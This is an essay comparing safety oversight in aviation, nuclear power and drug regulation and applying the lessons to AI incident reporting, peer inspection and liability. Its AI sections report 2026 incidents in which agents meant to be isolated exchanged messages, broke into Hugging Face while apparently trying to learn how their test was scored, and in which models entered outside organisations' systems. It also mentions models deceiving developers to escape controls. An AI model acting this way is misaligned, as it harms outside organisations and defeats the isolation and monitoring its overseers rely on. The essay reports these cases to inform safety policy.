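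On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after take-off from Portland. Nobody died. The panel filled an unused door opening. Boeing factory workers had removed it to repair nearby rivets and put it back without its four bolts. They had not recorded the removal, so nobody knew to inspect the work. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision and also faulted the FAA's inspections. In an FAA audit shortly afterwards, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks. The 2020 law had dealt mainly with how the FAA approves a design, but this accident came from how Boeing built the plane.

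### Oversight in 2026

After the blowout, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 of these planes a month, which directly affected its income. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. By then it had also restored some of Boeing's authority to certify finished planes as safe to fly, under closer supervision, with Boeing and FAA inspectors doing the work in alternate weeks.

In January 2026 the FAA announced what it called the largest reorganisation in its history. The agency promises a new safety office that will use one system to manage risk across the whole agency, replacing separate measures in different departments (FAA, 2026). According to AIN (2026), certification and oversight of manufacturers and airlines now belong to a different organisation, under the deputy administrator. The new structure may help the FAA combine warnings it used to handle separately, but it does not add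 engineers.

The NTSB is less independent than it was. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, without giving a reason, though the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. In March 2026 he dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican member. The White House accused Inman of misconduct, which he denies. In June the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes the ruling as overturning a 91-year-old precedent.

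*NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal* (Hoff, 2026) reports that a federal judge applied that ruling to the NTSB in the autumn and dismissed Brown's lawsuit. According to *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, the judge accepted that firing Brown broke the statute but held that the Constitution overrides it because board members exercise executive power. A board member who blames a federal agency can no longer count on serving a full term, though none of this shows that politics has changed a finding about a crash.

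### AI's incidents

AI has public lists of accidents but nothing like ASRS. The AI Incident Database, started in 2020 and modeled on aviation, collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The OECD's monitor gathers cases from the news. Both depend largely on what journalists and the public notice, so they miss most of what happens inside companies.

In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins, a professor of aviation, proposes an AI body modelled on CAST. Users would press a button to report an unsafe answer to both the company and the body, which would look for patterns across companies. Higgins notes that airlines agreed early on not to compete over safety. AI companies do compete over it, as Anthropic's recruiting shows. The button would also miss accidents during training and testing, when there are no users.

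Some governments now require AI companies to report incidents. In the EU, makers of the most capable general models must report serious ones to the European Commission's AI Office. The 2025 code of practice sets deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 days for other harms. Similar duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

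California gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law will allow 72 hours. California's definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape controls sometimes qualifies too. An AI system could therefore break into another company's computers, and its developer might not have to report it. The state keeps the reports confidential and publishes an anonymous yearly summary, which is useful for statistics but comes too late to warn other companies.

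The best test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the break-in. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Six weeks is quick compared with aviation, where an NTSB investigation often takes a year or more. The findings were also detailed and embarrassing for OpenAI. But METR and Redwood have no legal power to demand records, so they depended on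 the access OpenAI gave them. A Senate inquiry that followed in September can compel evidence, but the Senate has no permanent staff of technical investigators like the NTSB's.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. It disclosed a fourth case in September. Later that month OpenAI revealed that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer. Each time, the public learned of the incident weeks or months later, and mostly from the company responsible. Both companies paused some of their work, but no independent body had the job of checking whether the causes were the same or whether other developers had made the changes they needed.

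The earliest of Anthropic's cases came about three months before the attack on Hugging Face, much as United's near miss came before the TWA crash. A prompt warning might have led OpenAI to check how well it had isolated its own tests. But Anthropic could have given one only if it already knew what its models had done, and it is not clear from its July disclosure when it found out. Airliners record every flight, whereas OpenAI had monitored only some of its runs. Companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so a reporting system for AI would first need similarly complete recording.

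## Nuclear power: inspection by peers and shared liability

American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. By law they also share the cost of a serious accident, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors. The system has probably made American plants safer. But it failed to stop a dangerous fault from growing for years at a plant in Ohio, and in 2026 several new reactor companies were reluctant to join.

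### Why one accident threatened every operator

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

The accident at Three Mile Island also followed a near miss. In September 1977, a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. Their reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wanted the company to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island in time.

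The accident hurt every nuclear utility. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) temporarily stopped issuing operating licences and imposed new requirements on all plants, and public support for nuclear power fell. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that supporters of nuclear power in the 1950s already knew that an accident "could destroy the industry or at least set it back many years".

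President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident urged the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in Atlanta in December 1979. Cooperation was fairly easy because most utilities were regional monopolies and could help each other improve without losing customers. Joseph Rees, INPO's main historian, called his 1996 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

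### How INPO works

INPO needed people who understood reactors and could judge how others ran them. Many came from the navy, which had operated nuclear submarines since the 1950s under Admiral Hyman Rickover's strict system of training and inspection. INPO's first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and his successor, Zack Pate, had also been a submarine officer.

INPO describes its present methods in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. INPO has about 375 staff and a budget of $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues. About a third of its technical staff are on loan from nuclear companies for 18 to 24 months, and it expected to borrow about 650 more people for short assignments in 2025. The borrowed staff know how a plant works, and they take ideas back to their own plants.

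INPO visits each plant about every two years, alternating full reviews with smaller visits. The full reviews follow the rules of an international association that operators founded after the Chernobyl disaster. A full team of 18 to 25 people observes maintenance and other routine work, examines the management, and watches control-room crews deal with simulated emergencies. The team compares what it sees with INPO's standards, which often go beyond the law. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 (best) to 5 and reports its findings to the company's chief executive in person. Between visits, INPO staff monitor each plant's data for early signs of decline.

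INPO shares these scores with other chief executives but not with the public. Rees describes meetings at which INPO's president showed the executives the ratings of every company's plants. Claims Journal reported in 2010 that attendance at the meeting on evaluations was compulsory and that executives of weak plants had to explain themselves to their peers. Michael Morris, who chaired the utility American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at its two reactors but knew less about its coal-fired units.

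INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly because their answers stay private. But because of this secrecy, people living near a badly rated plant do not learn of its rating, and outsiders cannot check INPO's judgement.

INPO handles near misses more forcefully than NASA does in aviation. Plant operators must send INPO the most urgent event reports within six working days. NASA can only alert somebody to a hazard, whereas INPO's two most serious kinds of report contain recommendations that every member must act on. Inspectors later check whether the measures the plants took have worked.

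Training is accredited separately. An independent board reviews each plant's main training programmes every six years and can put them on probation or withdraw their accreditation. The NRC accepts accredited programmes as meeting its training rules. If the board withdraws accreditation because of a safety problem, the NRC inspects the plant immediately.

INPO has no power to fine a company or close a plant. It can complain to the chief executive, then to the board, and finally it can suspend the company's membership. Insurance makes that last threat serious. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up the plant after an accident, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells it. NEIL is a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic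 Losses* (Trout, 2024) points out that NEIL receives INPO's evaluations and requires its members to join INPO. Membership of INPO is officially voluntary, but operators of existing plants have little choice, because if they left they could lose insurance that the NRC requires.

The NRC can fine companies and close plants. Its inspectors check compliance with the law, while INPO looks at performance more broadly. If INPO finds a violation that a company has failed to report, it must make sure the NRC hears about it.

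### What one accident would cost the other owners

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear companies can owe the public after an accident. Congress passed it because companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them. In exchange, victims of a severe release of radioactive material do not have to prove that the operator was at fault.

Private insurance that a plant's owner buys for the site covers the first $500 million of damage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The cost of any further damage is divided equally among 95 reactors, the 94 now operating and a closed one in California.

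Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage to the public. After the site's insurance pays, $9.5 billion remains, so the owners of the 95 reactors owe $100 million per reactor. The charge is the same for the reactor that had the accident, so the owners of the other 94 pay $9.4 billion in total for those reactors. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the money would take just over four years.

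Owners can owe at most $165.9 million per reactor for one accident, including a 5% surcharge. Together with the site's own insurance, these payments would make about $16.3 billion available. Constellation, which owns many American reactors, puts its share of the common fund at about $3.5 billion in a company filing, *Commitments and Contingencies*. In the $10 billion example, it would owe roughly $2.1 billion even if the accident happened at another company's plant.

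Critics call the liability limit a subsidy because it spares owners the cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, in which three reactors released radiation, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would decide who paid the rest. Supporters answer that victims would receive money faster and more reliably than through ordinary lawsuits.

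The law gives owners a reason to watch one another, but it does not reward an owner for running a safer plant, because the shares are equal. Shared liability also cannot explain why the utilities founded INPO, because in 1979 they could owe at most $5 million per reactor and had more to fear from the public and the regulator. No accident has used up a site's own insurance. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, the most expensive accident so far.

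### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of INPO's influence began in the 1980s at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. In a letter to the company, INPO traced the problems back to an evaluation in December 1984. Three Mile Island Alert, a group critical of nuclear power, quotes from an evaluation that listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how people did their work. Pate warned that staff performance would not improve until the recipient of his letter personally acknowledged the need for change.

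Little changed. On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a tip that control-room operators were sleeping on duty, and a week later it ordered the plant to shut down, according to its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that the sleeping had gone on for at least five months and involved supervisors too.

INPO visited again that October and found little sign that the company had held its senior managers accountable. It then took the unusual step of sharing the warnings the company had ignored with the company's board and the NRC. According to Rees, as summarised by Trout, this led to the removal of the chief executive and the chief operating officer. The NRC later proposed a fine of $1.25 million, its largest until then, and separate fines for 33 operators (the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). The NRC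 allowed the plant to restart in 1989, after the company changed its management.

INPO had known about serious problems at the plant for more than two years before the shutdown, and its private warnings had not fixed them. It took an informant and a government order to close it. INPO later forced out the member's chief executive, which few industry bodies have done, but its pressure on the executives succeeded only after the closure had made their failure public and expensive.

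### Did plants become safer?

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. Utility officials give INPO much of the credit. A reactor that runs steadily has fewer breakdowns and emergency shutdowns, so the figure is some indication of safety as well as profit. A 1998 MIT study modelled INPO's effect and concluded that INPO had reduced unexpected shutdowns, according to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

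The rise does not show how much INPO achieved. The 60% comes from an unusually bad time, when plants were stopping to make changes the accident had made necessary. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, operators gained experience and learned to refuel faster, and some of the worst plants closed for good. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and the consolidation of plants under fewer owners had raised operating performance by about 10%. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with.

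Catherine Hausman (2014) studied whether the profit motive made nuclear plants more dangerous. From the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of America's reactors to companies that sold electricity on the open market. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs from customers, whereas the new owners kept whatever they saved, and some politicians feared they would neglect safety. Hausman compared how measures such as fires and workers' exposure to radiation changed at sold and unsold plants over the same period. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. The sold plants also operated more efficiently.

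A likely reason is that a commercial owner loses money every day a reactor stands still, and many of the faults that stop a reactor also make it less safe. Hausman's result differs from Rose's finding that less profitable airlines had more accidents, although Rose studied shortage of money and Hausman studied ownership. The NRC and INPO supervised both groups of plants, so Hausman could not show what commercial owners would do without supervision. She also could not measure the risk of a meltdown directly, because meltdowns are too rare.

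### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle for years, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing its cooling water, as Three Mile Island had.

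The warning signs included photographs from 2000 that showed rust-coloured deposits running down from the lid, and filters in the building that kept clogging with rust. In 2001, after another plant had found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked plants at similar risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the reactor next stopped for refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced this decision. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about its earlier inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

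INPO didn't prevent this either. Its teams visited plants roughly every two years, and investigators thought the corrosion had been developing for at least four, so inspectors had very probably visited while the hole was growing. Because INPO's reports are confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the inspectors missed the signs or reported them and the plant didn't act. According to the NRC report, INPO began special visits in 2003 to look for leaks and corrosion of this kind. The plant restarted in 2004, after losing two years of production.

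At Peach Bottom, the regulator acted after pressure from peers had failed. At Davis-Besse, INPO and the NRC failed at the same time, and the company's reluctance to stop a profitable reactor contributed to the delay in inspecting it. Hausman argues that owners lose money when reactors stop, but this incentive works against safety when an owner has to stop a reactor to look for a fault.

### Start-ups that have not joined

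New companies, many funded by technology investors, are now designing small reactors. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The pilot's schedule was tight because President Trump wanted its reactors to achieve a chain reaction by 4 July.

Oklo hoped to join INPO, perhaps that year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit, because INPO had designed its methods for large reactors and the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee very small ones. The objection is fair, since a company with a tiny reactor may not need all the procedures of a large plant. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, suggested that newcomers hesitate because they have not seen INPO's benefits and tend to regard it as more red tape. INPO said it had signed confidentiality agreements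 with seven other companies and was talking to five more.

These companies have less at stake in one another's safety than the older operators do. Reactors below 100 megawatts stay outside the shared fund, so their owners would not have to help pay for an accident elsewhere. Their own liability is capped at $560 million, and the federal government pays any part of that their insurance does not cover. An accident at a small reactor could still turn the public against large ones.

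The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by citing the industry's own safety culture and calls INPO's checks "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC is therefore relying more on INPO even though some future operators remain outside it.

### What AI has built so far

AI's nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Besides running the safety fund, the Forum publishes advice on testing models. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, much as INPO's members exchange event reports. However, the Forum does not send teams to inspect members' laboratories, give members scores that rival chief executives see, or accredit their staff training. It also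 has no link to compulsory insurance and no regulator it can turn to when a member ignores a warning.

AI companies have weaker reasons to help one another than the utilities had in 1979. An AI company can win a rival's customers and staff after the rival has an accident, which a regional electricity monopoly could not do. Still, an accident at one company can affect the others. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed most of the known break-ins of 2026, but the White House Accord that followed covered six companies.

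Shared liability for AI exists only as a proposal. Trout suggests making the developers of the most capable models liable for catastrophes and near-catastrophes that their systems cause. As in nuclear law, victims would not have to prove negligence, only the developer would be liable, and its liability would be capped. Developers would also have to buy insurance. Without that requirement, a company that could not pay for a catastrophe would have too little reason to prevent one, and the company that most underestimated the danger would tend to move fastest. Premiums would make both kinds of company pay for some of the risk in advance.

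*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes a narrower proposal. A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks only. A developer could not meet the insurance requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

With only six companies to share liability, each AI developer would have to pay $2.5 billion to provide the $15 billion that 95 reactors can provide at $158 million each. The largest could afford this, since Anthropic raised more than 30 times as much in its share sale. Each company would also bear a sixth of the cost of its own accident, instead of about a hundredth as in the nuclear scheme, so it would have more reason to be careful.

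Pricing the insurance would be harder, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to learn from and a new model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked. Trout expects the insurer to study how accidents could happen, as nuclear insurers do, and to inspect its customers. He acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes charged too little in order to win business, or rewarded paperwork instead of safety. The nuclear record doesn't show whether an AI insurer would do better, because nobody has separated the effect of insurance from the effects of INPO and the NRC.

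Outside inspection has made more progress. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and follow its models during development. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors are the most concrete step so far, although they give less access than Altman promised.

Embedded evaluators could see more than an INPO team that visits every two years. They mostly come from small independent organisations, so a company doesn't have to show its secrets to competitors, but few of them have run a frontier company's training systems. AI also has no equivalent of the nuclear navy, which trained many people on similar reactors outside the industry. Evaluators who work at several companies could compare them, if their contracts let them use what they learn at one company when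 they judge another.

The evaluators' power to get a problem fixed is less certain than their access. Under the White House Accord, their findings should go to a committee of the company's own board. If that committee ignored a warning, as Philadelphia Electric's managers did, no American regulator could order the company to stop training a model.

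## Pharmaceuticals: proof before sale

An American drug company may not sell a new medicine until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and effective. American law does not require the same of AI companies, which can usually release a model once their own managers are satisfied. Drug companies had the same freedom until Congress removed it with laws passed in 1938 and 1962. For decades afterwards, however, they could still keep unfavourable results from doctors, and the FDA now depends on the industry for much of its budget.

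### How the burden of proof moved to the seller

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, one of the first drugs to work against bacterial infections. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, without testing whether the mixture was safe. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995) puts the death toll at 105. Many of the dead were children. FDA inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons made, and those six gallons caused all the deaths.

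No law had required a safety test. Ryan notes in a short history for the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy that mislabelling was the most serious charge available. Massengill had called its product an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, but it contained none. According to the FDA, a bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress for five years. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the bill's supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments by 1937, and that the deaths hastened its passage. From June 1938 companies had to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, though they could go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

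In 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey. She repeatedly found it incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. Her husband, a pharmacologist, described one part as "an interesting collection of meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. In February 1961 she read a doctor's letter in a British journal about nerve damage in patients who took thalidomide. That May she told Merrell that the applicant had to prove the drug safe.

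Kelsey held thalidomide back because the evidence for its safety was poor. She did not know that it caused birth defects. Researchers in Germany and Australia later linked the drug to severe deformities, which by the FDA's account affected thousands of babies. The United States had 17 known cases, although the drug never went on sale there.

The near disaster helped to pass another stalled bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had wanted it to control drug prices. Congress dropped that part and in October 1962 unanimously passed the rest, with new provisions that the FDA had drafted. Companies now had to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and to report serious side effects after it went on sale. They also had to wait for the FDA's approval, however long it took. According to the Neal Museum at West Virginia University, government contractors then tested whether the drugs approved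 since 1938 worked. The main reform of 1962, proof of effectiveness, dealt with a different problem from the one that had frightened the public, since the 1938 safety rule had been enough to stop thalidomide.

The 1962 law led to today's sequence of trials. After laboratory and animal tests, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, in Phase 1 to find a tolerable dose. In Phase 2, they look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 usually involves hundreds or thousands of patients, whom they randomly assign to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an existing treatment. The company designs and pays for these trials, but FDA staff can analyse the individual patient data and reach their own conclusions.

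### What a trial cannot rule out

Even an honest trial can miss a rare harm. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a fraction *p* of the people who take it. The chance that none of *n* patients suffers liver failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the 95% upper limit on the rate of the harm is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

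If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If half of the 3,000 receive a placebo instead, that upper limit rises to 1 in 500, because only patients who take the drug count. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 2,000. A trial with 3,000 people on the drug would show no cases about 22% of the time, but if a million people then took it, about 500 would have liver failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, a trial would need roughly 6,000 people on the drug.

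Monitoring therefore has to continue after a drug goes on sale. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to the FDA, which can add warnings or ask the company to withdraw the drug. Since 2007 it has also been able to require further studies after approval. Wallach, Egilman and colleagues (2018), in *Timeliness of Postmarket Studies for New Pharmaceuticals Approved Between 2009 and 2012*, describe a shift towards judging drugs over their whole "lifecycle", including their time on the market. This lets patients get a drug sooner, but protects them only if companies finish the later studies. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*, reports a claim in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA was doing too little to make companies finish them, which the agency denied.

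Harms that are already common are also hard to detect. Merck's painkiller Vioxx, approved in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks. But many older people have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor could not tell whether the drug had caused a particular one. Researchers could detect the increased risk only by comparing a group of people who took Vioxx with a group who didn't.

By 2000 Merck had compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in a trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis. Heart attacks were roughly four times as common in the Vioxx group. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx raised the risk or naproxen lowered it. In 2005 the editors of the journal that had published the results complained that the article left out three more heart attacks in the Vioxx group, which at least two of its authors had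 known about. Merck replied that these had occurred after the cut-off date for the analysis.

The FDA added information about heart risks to Vioxx's label in 2002, but the drug stayed on sale until September 2004. Merck withdrew it after a placebo-controlled trial of whether it prevented bowel growths found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes in the Vioxx group. The FDA had known about the earlier warning sign for four years but had not made Merck run a trial designed to settle the question. It did not yet have the powers it gained in 2007.

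### The missing antidepressant trials

Doctors could at least read about most of the evidence on Vioxx, but they often could not do so for antidepressants. Companies that want a drug approved must give the FDA the results of all their Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, but for a long time they could choose which ones to send to medical journals. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles.

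The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat the placebo on the outcome the company had chosen in advance. The other 36 were negative or questionable. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the full count of what happened to them:

| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
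| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found that 94% of the trials were positive, but according to the FDA's files only 51% were. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective. Patients on the drug improved more than patients on the placebo by 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. Turner's study shows that the drugs still beat the placebo on average, but that doctors were weighing their side effects against an exaggerated benefit.

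Some trials counted as "not published" did appear in journals. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that only nine of the 74 trials were missing entirely, while another 23 appeared only in articles that combined several trials, where the negative results were hard to find. Only 5% of these combined articles reached a negative conclusion, always about safety. Other companies published a trial but changed its main outcome. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer drugs to the 74, and counted ten negative trials that became positive in print because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or presented a secondary outcome as the main one.

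### Registering trials in advance

Registering a trial before it starts remedies much of this. The researchers state publicly what they will test, on whom, and which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. Outsiders can then notice if the trial goes unreported or its main outcome changes. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results.

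Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant study for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The share of negative trials whose journal articles agreed with the FDA rose from 11% for the older drugs, counted slightly differently than in the original study, to 47% for the newer ones. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals, but six of the 15 negative ones did not, including all five for one drug, vilazodone. There was no such bias for the two drugs approved in 2013.

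Registration may not be the only cause of the improvement, since lawsuits and Turner's own first study had drawn attention to antidepressants. Enforcement of the 2007 law has also been weak. By 2022 the government had left more than $5 billion in possible fines uncollected.

Registration may have had a larger effect on trials of heart drugs. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the American government's heart institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance but none of the earlier ones.

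Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations. About 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo, so the later drugs were not tested against tougher comparisons. Industry involvement was common after 2000, which should have produced more positive results. Most suggestively, 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the success rate might have stayed close to its old level.

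Among trials whose main outcome was death, heart attack, stroke or a similar event, the share showing a benefit fell from 7 of 14 early trials to 1 of 21 later ones, by a rough count from the study's tables. More than half of the early trials instead measured things like blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can change more easily than it can prevent deaths, but that doesn't seem to explain the fall.

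The study cannot prove that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Ordinary heart care improved over the same years, so new treatments had less room to improve outcomes, and the institute became more involved in running its trials. Very large trials also often find no significant benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 such trials significantly favoured the treatment. Registration probably explains a good part of the change from 57% to 8%, but nobody has worked out how much.

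### Who pays the FDA's reviewers

By the late 1980s the main complaint about the FDA was that it was too slow. AIDS patients protested outside its headquarters in 1988 because people were dying while they waited for drugs. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying fees that allowed the FDA to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide on most applications by a deadline, now usually ten months, or six for drugs that could be an important advance. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years.

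The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. They now cover roughly two thirds of the cost of its wider programme for human drugs.

In March 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later by the agency or given a "black box", the most serious kind of warning. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. A senior official added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

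Carpenter admitted that he had missed several warnings, said the FDA's records had gaps too, and published corrected figures. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The revised percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few drugs can change them substantially.

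In Carpenter's data, drugs approved after the deadline had fewer problems. They should have done at least as badly if the whole explanation were that reviewers take longer over drugs that already look risky. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern over a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They suggest that reviewers in a hurry spend too little time on a drug's label and on plans for managing its risks. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli used what they considered cleaner data and allowed more for differences between drugs, and the link was no longer statistically significant. Neither side was disinterested. Nardinelli, for example, was an FDA economist.

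Cohen, Gurun and Li's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) supports Carpenter's general idea. It found that regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December and at the ends of months, and that these drugs later have more reported harms. The date a review ends does not itself make a drug more dangerous, although companies may time their applications around the calendar. Together, these studies make it likely that hurried reviews let some risks through, but they do not show that the fees themselves bought favourable decisions. A company pays its fee whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug, and it cannot take its application to a more lenient American regulator. Carpenter proposed steadier growth in the FDA's resources and less reliance on deadlines (Harvard News Office, 2008).

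Reviewers may also avoid antagonizing drug companies because they expect to work for them later. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported in 2016 that of 26 cancer and blood-disease reviewers who had left the FDA, 15 went on to work for or advise drug companies. This does not show that anyone approved a bad drug to please a future employer. People who can judge a drug trial have few other places to use that skill, and a company might value a reviewer who had been hard to satisfy.

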